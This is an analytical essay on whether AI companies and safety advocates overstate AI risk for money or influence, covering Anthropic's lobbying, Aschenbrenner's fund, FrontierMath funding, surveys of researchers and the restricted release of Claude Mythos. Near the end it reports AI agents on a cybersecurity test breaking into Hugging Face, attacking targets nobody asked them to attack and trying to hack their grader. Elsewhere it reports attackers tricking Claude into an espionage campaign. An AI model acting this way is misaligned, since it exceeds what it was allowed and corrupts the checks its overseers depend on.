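We can learn a little more from Anthropic's conduct over SB 1047, because that bill threatened developers with large fines. Anthropic gave it some support while the rest of the industry was asking for a veto, which counts against the idea that it only backs rules that place no burden on it. But it had first persuaded legislators to weaken the enforcement, and it never explicitly asked Newsom to sign the bill. A company might act this way if it was both worried about catastrophe and wary of regulators. It would hardly have asked for a weaker law if it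 was trying to build a barrier against competitors.

The election spending cost more. Anthropic put about $40 million into Public First Action when the White House was already hostile to it, and a company interested only in profit might have preferred to stay on good terms with the government. However, political spending can buy influence even as it makes enemies, and Anthropic later drafted a federal bill that would need support in Congress.

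To tell the two motives apart, critics would need to see how Anthropic responds to a rule that hurts it more than its competitors, such as a limit on selling to businesses, or a ban on using AI to build better AI if Anthropic were ahead in doing so. Neither California bill contained such a rule.

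## Forecasters and test makers with money at stake

The fights over state laws and elections were partly about how powerful AI will become. Nobody has experience with transformative AI, so people who warn about it have to reason from today's models, whereas a doctor who warns about a drug can point to patients who took it. Many of the people who know today's models best work for the companies that sell them, and academics often lack access to the newest ones. Professional forecasters' records of accuracy come from questions that resolve within a few years. Safety researchers have thought about the danger longest, but many chose the subject because they already feared AI.

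### A closely knit field

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examines how AI safety researchers became a recognisable group of experts. Ahmed presented the work in progress at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. The paper treats the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the team's method as ethnography, based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

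Ahmed's team identified four channels that hold the community together. Career advisers and people on web forums recruit newcomers and tell them which work matters. Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive. Research papers turn worries about AI into technical problems, and prize competitions pay people to work on them. The team imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. At each step she meets people who share her assumptions. The team concluded that the channels reinforce one another and that members carry their ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

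If that is right, these experts' agreement is less independent than one would expect from their number. But the study had no comparison group. Heart surgeons also train, hire and cite each other, and that is not evidence that heart disease is exaggerated. Ahmed is also a critic of the field. The podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* summarizes her view that the community is propped up by urgency that it keeps reproducing. Her paper appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Hendrix reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors think a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say.

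The prizes are weaker evidence of conformity than they seem. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. One of the two first prizes went to economists who argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to a researcher who criticized a well-known argument for a sudden loss of control over AI. A funder that wanted only agreement would probably not have given those essays its top prizes.

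Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives stronger support to Ahmed's account. It describes a field where funders, researchers and company staff often live together, date each other and hire from the same circle. The independent researcher Alex Altair said that a stranger who applies for a job needs vetting, whereas "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic publishing, and one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. This criticism came from inside the funding network, since Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024.

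Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how cut off safety researchers are from researchers who study AI's present harms. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

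In one study, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, far more than when the field labels were shuffled at random. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so the fields could separate further if a few people left.

The divide is real but less complete than those figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as mixed because they had used terms from both fields. But the count excludes preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears, so it may miss the most isolated people. They found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, which gives little support to the complaint that safety has crowded out ethics, at least at these conferences.

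### Paid for accuracy or for attention

Forecasters can profit from being right or from being noticed. A bet pays only whoever is right, so both sides have a reason to say what they actually expect. Donations, followers and speaking invitations come when a prediction is published, often years before anyone can check it, and frightening predictions usually attract more of them than dull ones.

Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning. When the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan therefore paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists on January 1, 2030. If Yudkowsky could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, the $200 he might owe after 13 years was worth about $155 at the start, so the deal favoured him only if he put the chance of extinction above roughly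 35%. That makes the bet informative about his beliefs, though he might have risked $100 just to appear sincere in public.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a far larger bet. He had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and then on safety at OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the real reason was his complaint about poor security. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI would match human abilities within a few years and then far exceed them. He urged the United States to take the technology as seriously as a weapon and stay ahead of China.

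Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that the researcher launched a hedge fund at the same time as the prophecy and gave it the same name. Its first backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in businesses that would benefit from an AI boom, such as chip makers and power companies, and bet against businesses that might lose from it.

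Aschenbrenner was open about the connection. In a biography published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he said he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In a June 2024 interview, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "a lot of money to be made", that he wanted the independence to speak publicly, and that the firm would do badly if his forecast was wrong. A spokesperson said that almost all of Aschenbrenner's wealth was in the fund.

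He had less to lose than the size of the bet implies, though the stake seems to reward accuracy. He repeated to Patel a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him. If AGI came, his talents would lose their value but the fund would make him rich, and if it didn't, he would still be clever and in his twenties. Most of the money also belongs to other people. Hedge funds commonly charge a yearly percentage of assets as well as a share of profits. At 2%, a fund with $10 billion would collect $200 million a year even if it made no profit, so a manager gains by persuading investors as well as by being right.

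Accurate forecasts don't reliably produce profits. Aschenbrenner's fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, he reported this to investors and asked for new money by August 1. Days later AI shares fell, the banks that had lent to the fund demanded cash, and he had to sell most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel, just before some of those shares recovered. Companies were still building data centres rapidly, much as he had predicted, but he had borrowed too much to survive a bad month.

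The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. An investment of $100 in January would have grown to $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $189 by the end of September, when $100 invested at the start of July would have been worth $35. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) cites CNBC's estimate that the fund's assets were $45 billion at their peak and about $10 billion afterwards. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) gives an earlier size of "more than $20bn", perhaps because it does not count borrowed money. Several of the fund's new holdings fell sharply in October, so the full-year return may be lower.

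About half of what remains is in Anthropic. wallstreet-online's *Kurz vor dem Anthropic-IPO* reports that the fund bought in at a valuation of just over $60 billion in February 2025, and that Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Dario Amodei. In November 2026 Aschenbrenner told his investors that Anthropic was "shockingly cheap". IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that his more optimistic projection puts Anthropic's sales at an annual rate of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027, whereas analysts expect $130 billion for all of that year. If other people believe him, his shares rise before anyone knows whether he was right. His trades will be better evidence of what he believes than the letter. He has said the fund may reduce its holding, though any manager with half his fund in one company would have reason to do that.

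His bet pays if companies spend heavily on AI and sell a lot of it, which could happen whether or not AI ever threatens anyone. Some safety researchers told Goldman he had turned their warnings into a sales pitch, and a former colleague thought he had either stopped worrying about extinction or was being disingenuous. But he could fear extinction and still hope to profit from AI, as could Anthropic's leaders.

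Whatever his motives, the effects of his fund and essay worried people who agreed with much of the essay. A former strategist in the effective altruism community said that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to AI. That is doubtful for listed shares, because the buyer pays another investor and not the company. It is more plausible for Anthropic, which was still raising money privately. In *ChanaMessinger's Shortform*, an effective altruist who was nervous about the fund still expected the essay's influence on governments to matter more. So did the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who feared that people who wanted to speed up AI would use the essay to justify a race with China.

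Aschenbrenner has forecast investment more accurately than politics. He was roughly right about investment in AI infrastructure, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, May 2026) found that most of his political proposals had made no progress or been reversed. For example, laboratories had not merged, and the government had loosened export controls. His prediction of some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 is not yet due.

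### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

People who design tests for AI models also shape what others believe about progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its original, very hard mathematics problems, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch's paper did not acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark until after that announcement.

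The following month, Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that OpenAI had funded the work and could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set OpenAI had not seen.

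OpenAI stood to gain from a high score on a test that looked independent, and Epoch had gained a customer. Neither fact shows that anyone cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI had got its higher score with more computing power, a different version of the model and possibly a different selection of problems, any of which could explain the gap. Epoch published the lower score even though it embarrassed OpenAI, which is good evidence that OpenAI's money had not bought Epoch's results. The harm came from keeping OpenAI's interest secret, which meant that readers in December could not take it into account.

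That same April, Besiroglu and two other Epoch researchers started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Friedman, Gross and Patrick Collison of Stripe, who had backed Aschenbrenner, also invested in Mechanize. People who had given Epoch money or data because they wanted neutral information about a dangerous technology had reason to feel misled, but the researchers' later move into business did not make that information less accurate.

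### Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI shares

Daniel Kokotajlo took a financial risk to criticise his employer. He joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and threatened to cancel the shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was around 85% of his family's wealth.

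Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares. But Kokotajlo could not have counted on this when he refused to sign, so he was still taking a financial risk. His refusal is evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, but it has no bearing on whether his predicted dates for AGI are right.

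In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors, including Scott Alexander, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the systems kill everyone. The story reached a very large audience, and Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. Kokotajlo now benefits from attention and alarm, because he runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that depends on donors who share his concern.

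The dates in *AI 2027* make it easier to check than most warnings. Kokotajlo had also published a forecast in August 2021, covering AI up to 2026, before he worked for OpenAI or had an organisation to fund. In November 2025 he said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story and that he now expected AGI around 2030. Someone who cared only about attention would have had little reason to announce that AGI was further away.

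### Sceptics with investments and jobs

People who doubt the predictions have the same kinds of stakes. The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, said in November 2026 that he held a large position that would pay if Nvidia, Palantir and chip shares fell, according to Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse*. His position rewards him for being right, but like Aschenbrenner he can profit sooner if his opinion moves the market. He also began selling a newsletter in 2025, so he too benefits from attention. A crash in AI shares would not prove that the technology was harmless, just as the dot-com crash did not prove that the internet was unimportant.

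Yann LeCun, who had accused Altman and Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company to develop an alternative to large language models. Investors have a reason to fund it if they agree with his argument that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He held this opinion for years before the company existed, which counts in his favour, just as the early dates count in Tallinn's.

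Employers can reward reassurance as well as alarm. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff there faced "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. Another said policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications. If those accounts are typical, OpenAI's published research understates the risks, whereas the motive claim suggests it would overstate them.

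### Surveys of researchers

Surveying thousands of researchers reduces the influence of any one person's shares. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The table compares their October 2023 survey with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Group | Question | Median answer |
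|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Conference authors | Chance that humans fail to control AI and this causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasters with strong records in the tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

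Most of the conference authors were not part of the safety movement, and few would have gained by exaggerating in an anonymous questionnaire. Their answers are strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear for their own benefit. But their estimates were far below those of many prominent campaigners, and forecasters with no professional connection to AI gave lower estimates still. This is roughly what one would expect if the selection claim were true. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism event, compared with 9% of the other forecasters.

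Those forecasters were independent, but they underestimated AI progress by more than the specialists did. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

None of these figures covers only academics without company ties. Conference authors include company employees, and many professors consult for companies or take their grants. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 American AI experts, published in 2025, compared those at universities with those at private companies, though it asked about trust and not extinction. At universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. Company employees may be more trusting because their jobs influence them or because people who distrust companies avoid working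 for them.

Academics have interests too. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" among students. Professors who want students and grants have some reason to work on it.

The surveys have more basic weaknesses. Only about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. In the table, the 10% estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI should not be higher than the 5% estimate for extinction from AI by any means, because the second includes the first. Different people answered the two questions, and the wording evidently affected their answers. Grace's team also asked some people when machines would do every task better than people and others when machines could do every occupation. The middle estimates were 2047 and 2116.

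Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper on why they disagree about the danger of AI. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because doing so helps achieve almost any goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. Safety advocates can take this as evidence that learning about the ideas makes people more concerned, but Ahmed's study suggests that people learn the vocabulary by joining a community that is already concerned.

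*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who were asked not to defer to other people's opinions. They disagreed more than an outsider might have guessed. Open Philanthropy has funded both AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute, so even the attempts to find out what independent experts think have relied on money from the movement's largest donor.

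## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Critics say that announcing a model is too dangerous to release is a way of advertising it. Outsiders cannot try the model and have to rely on the developer's description. The critics' main examples are GPT-2, which OpenAI held back in 2019, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in 2026. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark helped write the GPT-2 announcement before they left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

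### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. In February 2019, the company announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would release only a much smaller version and a technical paper, because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam.

The announcement was more modest than its later reputation. OpenAI called withholding GPT-2 an experiment and said it was not sure this was the right decision. It admitted that the model usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It also expected that other researchers could copy the model. The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from a Slate headline, not from OpenAI's post.

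Critics immediately accused OpenAI of hype. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that the company was hinting at dangers without backing them up. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discussed the charge but also described the author's shock at how well the model wrote. In late 2016, the author had searched the output of an earlier kind of model for a single plausible sentence.

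OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. By August it knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that readers rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already released, so withholding it longer would have achieved little. Researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

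Critics of Mythos now cite GPT-2 as an earlier false alarm. A column carried by The Lowdown Blog (2026) compares the Slate headline with the coverage of Mythos, notes that Amodei was at OpenAI in 2019, and calls withholding a model "a clever bit of marketing". GPT-2 did turn out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI was not alone in worrying about it. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute built a similar model, GROVER, and also withheld its largest versions, though they were not trying to sell it.

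OpenAI had no product on sale either, but it wanted staff and money. Its announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs, and later that year Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Nobody has shown that the publicity helped bring in the investment. The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's judgement than about its motives. If a developer withholds harmless models as readily as dangerous ones, the public can infer little about a model's danger from the decision to withhold it.

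### LeCun and the report of an AI-driven cyberattack

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation against about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The attackers tricked Claude into doing most of the work and broke into a few of their targets. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

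Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun then accused Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would shut out open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

Anthropic's post did not mention open-weight models or ask for regulation. It advised security teams to use AI for defence, which gave them a reason to buy Claude. But the story also embarrassed Anthropic, because the attackers had got past the safeguards of a closed model, and a senator might well conclude that closed models needed stricter rules. LeCun could answer that Anthropic was at least able to spot the attackers and cut them off, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do. Readers could notice this advantage of closed models without Anthropic pointing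 it out.

His complaint about the quality of the evidence is harder to dismiss. Anthropic held the records of how the attackers had used Claude, so outsiders could do little to check its account. Anthropic first reported that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests in all, often several per second, which made its own story less impressive.

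LeCun has since gone further, saying at the VivaTech conference that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, does not stop anyone from releasing model weights. A law that did would hurt LeCun, because his new company, AMI Labs, is committed to open source and has raised €1 billion, according to TechCentral.ie.

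### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026 through a data leak. Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and said it would not offer it to the public. The company explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

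Anthropic expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to build similar models soon, so it wanted the people who maintain important software to find and repair the flaws first. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. Anthropic hoped to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

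Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told the BBC that such announcements belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes an older example that supports her claim. OpenAI published an alarming anecdote about GPT-4 in a system card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's tests and failures. It left out the prompts and the human help behind the anecdote, which made GPT-4 sound more independent than it was.

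In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing security tools or said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. She also argues that refusing even a limited release for independent testing kept experts from checking Anthropic's claims, and that the company could present this decision as a public service. Ajder, another commentator quoted there, disagrees and says the claims "appear to be substantial".

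The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he rejects the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and blames journalists for repeating it uncritically. Some of the criticism came from effective altruists. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that people should read the documents published with a new model as advertising, and criticizes Robert Wiblin, who had defended AI safety against Dylan Matthews in 2015, for mostly restating Anthropic's claims. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on that question.

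### The missing error rates

*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on security specialist Davi Ottenheimer's blog flyingpenguin, points out that the 244-page system card gives neither a count of the flaws Mythos found nor a rate of false reports. Without that rate, readers can't tell how many of the reported flaws are real. The figure of "thousands" appeared only in the launch posts.

Anthropic published its first error rates on May 22, in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). They come from its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

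| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws reported by Mythos Preview | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| High or critical reports that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. About 9% of the reports checked were false, and another 28% described real flaws that were less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic estimated from this that its scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws. But as Ottenheimer notes, the 90.6% success rate comes from the 1,752 reports that people checked. It applies to the unchecked reports only if the checked ones were typical, and Anthropic did not explain how it had selected them.

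About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found that only 2,736 of 26,153 findings had reached the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic also claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard, more than twice the number in the ledger.

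Withdrawals outnumber fixes, which Garrity thinks casts doubt on the claimed success rate. The comparison is weak, because a maintainer may need months to repair a real flaw, while Anthropic can withdraw a mistaken report once someone notices the error. Withdrawals are 9% of the ledger, close to the error rate Anthropic had given, though more may follow. The gap in severity ratings is more damaging, since Anthropic emphasised high and critical flaws when it announced the project.

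### Epoch AI's review

On June 11, Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. The review distinguishes between two skills that an attacker needs and that the announcement had treated as one. The first is finding a weakness in software. The second is building an exploit, which means working out how to use a known weakness to make a program do something it should not.

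Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index of models' skill at exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some testers had found the two models equal, which Epoch attributes to their using either an early version of Mythos or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

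Epoch attributes much of the jump to four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, a connection Epoch does not discuss. The fourth, from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also indicates a jump. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute calls the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Its test also partly answers Khlaaf's objection, because the institute is independent of Anthropic and had access to the model.

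The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of computing at the time, and more searching would find more flaws even if the model were no better than earlier ones. The start-up AISLE said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large program for one.

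The best test may be curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos reported five flaws in curl. One was real and of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and three were mistakes. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools. Epoch concludes that older models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos is mainly better at judging which are real and serious.

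So Anthropic did not invent the danger, but it described a leap in both skills when the evidence firmly supports a leap in only one. Some evidence supports Schneier's flat denial about the other.

### What the restriction cost and what it earned

Anthropic kept its best model off the open market for nine weeks. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that pass most requests about hacking or dangerous biology to a weaker model. It reserved a less restricted version, Mythos 5, for vetted partners. OpenAI had begun to catch up by mid-May, when Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests that put a specialised version of GPT-5.5 level with Mythos. By waiting, Anthropic gave up some of the time when it could have sold an ability that nobody else had.

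Anthropic may not have given up many sales by withholding Mythos, because it may not have had the capacity to serve every customer. In April, Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up, said in Fortune's *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026) that he shared the company's worries about misuse but thought a shortage of resources was also a reason for the restriction. The terms of the June release support his view. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that subscribers would have Fable for two weeks and then pay extra until Anthropic had enough capacity.

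In a risk report, Anthropic said its own staff used Mythos Preview "heavily" for programming and generating data. Its engineers thus had a tool that most of their competitors lacked, and withholding the model may have helped preserve Anthropic's lead.

The restriction also brought Anthropic closer to valuable customers. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Fortune that the project was "pretty great brand-building" and would appeal to the security chiefs of large companies. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best generally available model before Fable. At least six of the 11 launch partners (Amazon, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia) had invested in Anthropic or belonged to companies that had. They run much of the world's software, so an impartial person might have picked them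 too, but their smaller competitors had to wait for access. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion that spring, though it had been rising steeply for a year before the public heard of Mythos.

Alarm about its models also hurt Anthropic. On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both new models because it feared that hostile users would get around the safeguards. The order barred foreigners even inside the United States, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates the models' return to July 1. Sam Altman had mocked Anthropic for announcing a bomb and selling the bomb shelter. *Open platforms beat power plays*, which quotes him, observes that marketing a product this way makes the government more likely to believe the company and restrict the product.

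The settlement gives some support to the claim that safety warnings strengthen a few developers. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. The company also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of rating the severity of attempts to defeat safeguards, which it hoped would become the basis of industry-wide rules. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases and export controls could concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. If small developers later have to follow standards that these four companies wrote, critics will have a much stronger case than they could make from nine weeks of publicity.

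### Evidence that would separate caution from marketing

A cautious company and one seeking publicity would both have announced Mythos in April, so the announcement isn't evidence of either motive. The two should behave differently later, once caution starts to cost them money.

A cautious company would release the model when it had met its own conditions, regardless of commercial deadlines. Anthropic's conditions were better safeguards and time for defenders to make repairs. On May 22 it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such models. It released Fable 18 days later, just over a week after filing confidentially for its stock market listing. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, said the company now felt more confident in its guardrails.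 It may have been testing them for months, since in April it planned to try new safeguards on a less powerful model first. But by the May update, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The timing suggests that commercial pressure shortened the wait.

Anthropic still had a restriction in October, after the product had gone on sale, when an advertiser would have had little reason to keep one. It set up three levels of access for security professionals who wanted fewer safeguards and required them to prove who they were. This is the best evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because those customers were willing to pay.

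Rules written in advance would be more convincing than a decision made for one model. Anthropic has such rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but they did not require it to withhold Mythos, according to the system card quoted in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. One reader there took this to mean that the policy had failed, and another that the danger was confined to hacking. Anthropic chose to restrict the model and could lift the restriction at any time. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses Anthropic of neglecting a reporting duty that the policy did impose.

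Openness to unwelcome results is another sign of good faith, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It gave the British institute access and published error rates showing that its model overstated the severity of many flaws. But it published those rates six weeks after the headlines, and it still has not published the comparison with ordinary security tools that Khlaaf asked for.

Finally, a company that is cautious on principle should be willing to withhold a model when others warn that it is dangerous. Bove cites a Politico report that the Trump administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted. Amodei may have had good reason to trust the safeguards more than officials did. But Anthropic would not accept the government's judgement in June, after asking the public in April to accept its own judgement that a model was too dangerous to sell.

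## Amodei's 2026 proposal to slow AI development and the evaluator he named

Three months after resisting the government's request to withdraw Fable, Dario Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on September 12, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. In it, Amodei acknowledged that people had already accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. The essay drew more of the same accusations because he wanted the government to let competing companies discuss how fast they should all move.

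### The essay and its three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He added that milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

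Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models sometimes go wrong in ways researchers can study, so he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The argument is plausible, but its timing also suits Anthropic. The company trailed OpenAI in 2023, but by September 2026 it was "currently winning that AI race", according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

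| Step | What Amodei proposed | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check a company's safety practices and report incidents | Anthropic had committed to this alone and let evaluators in; OpenAI had promised to follow |
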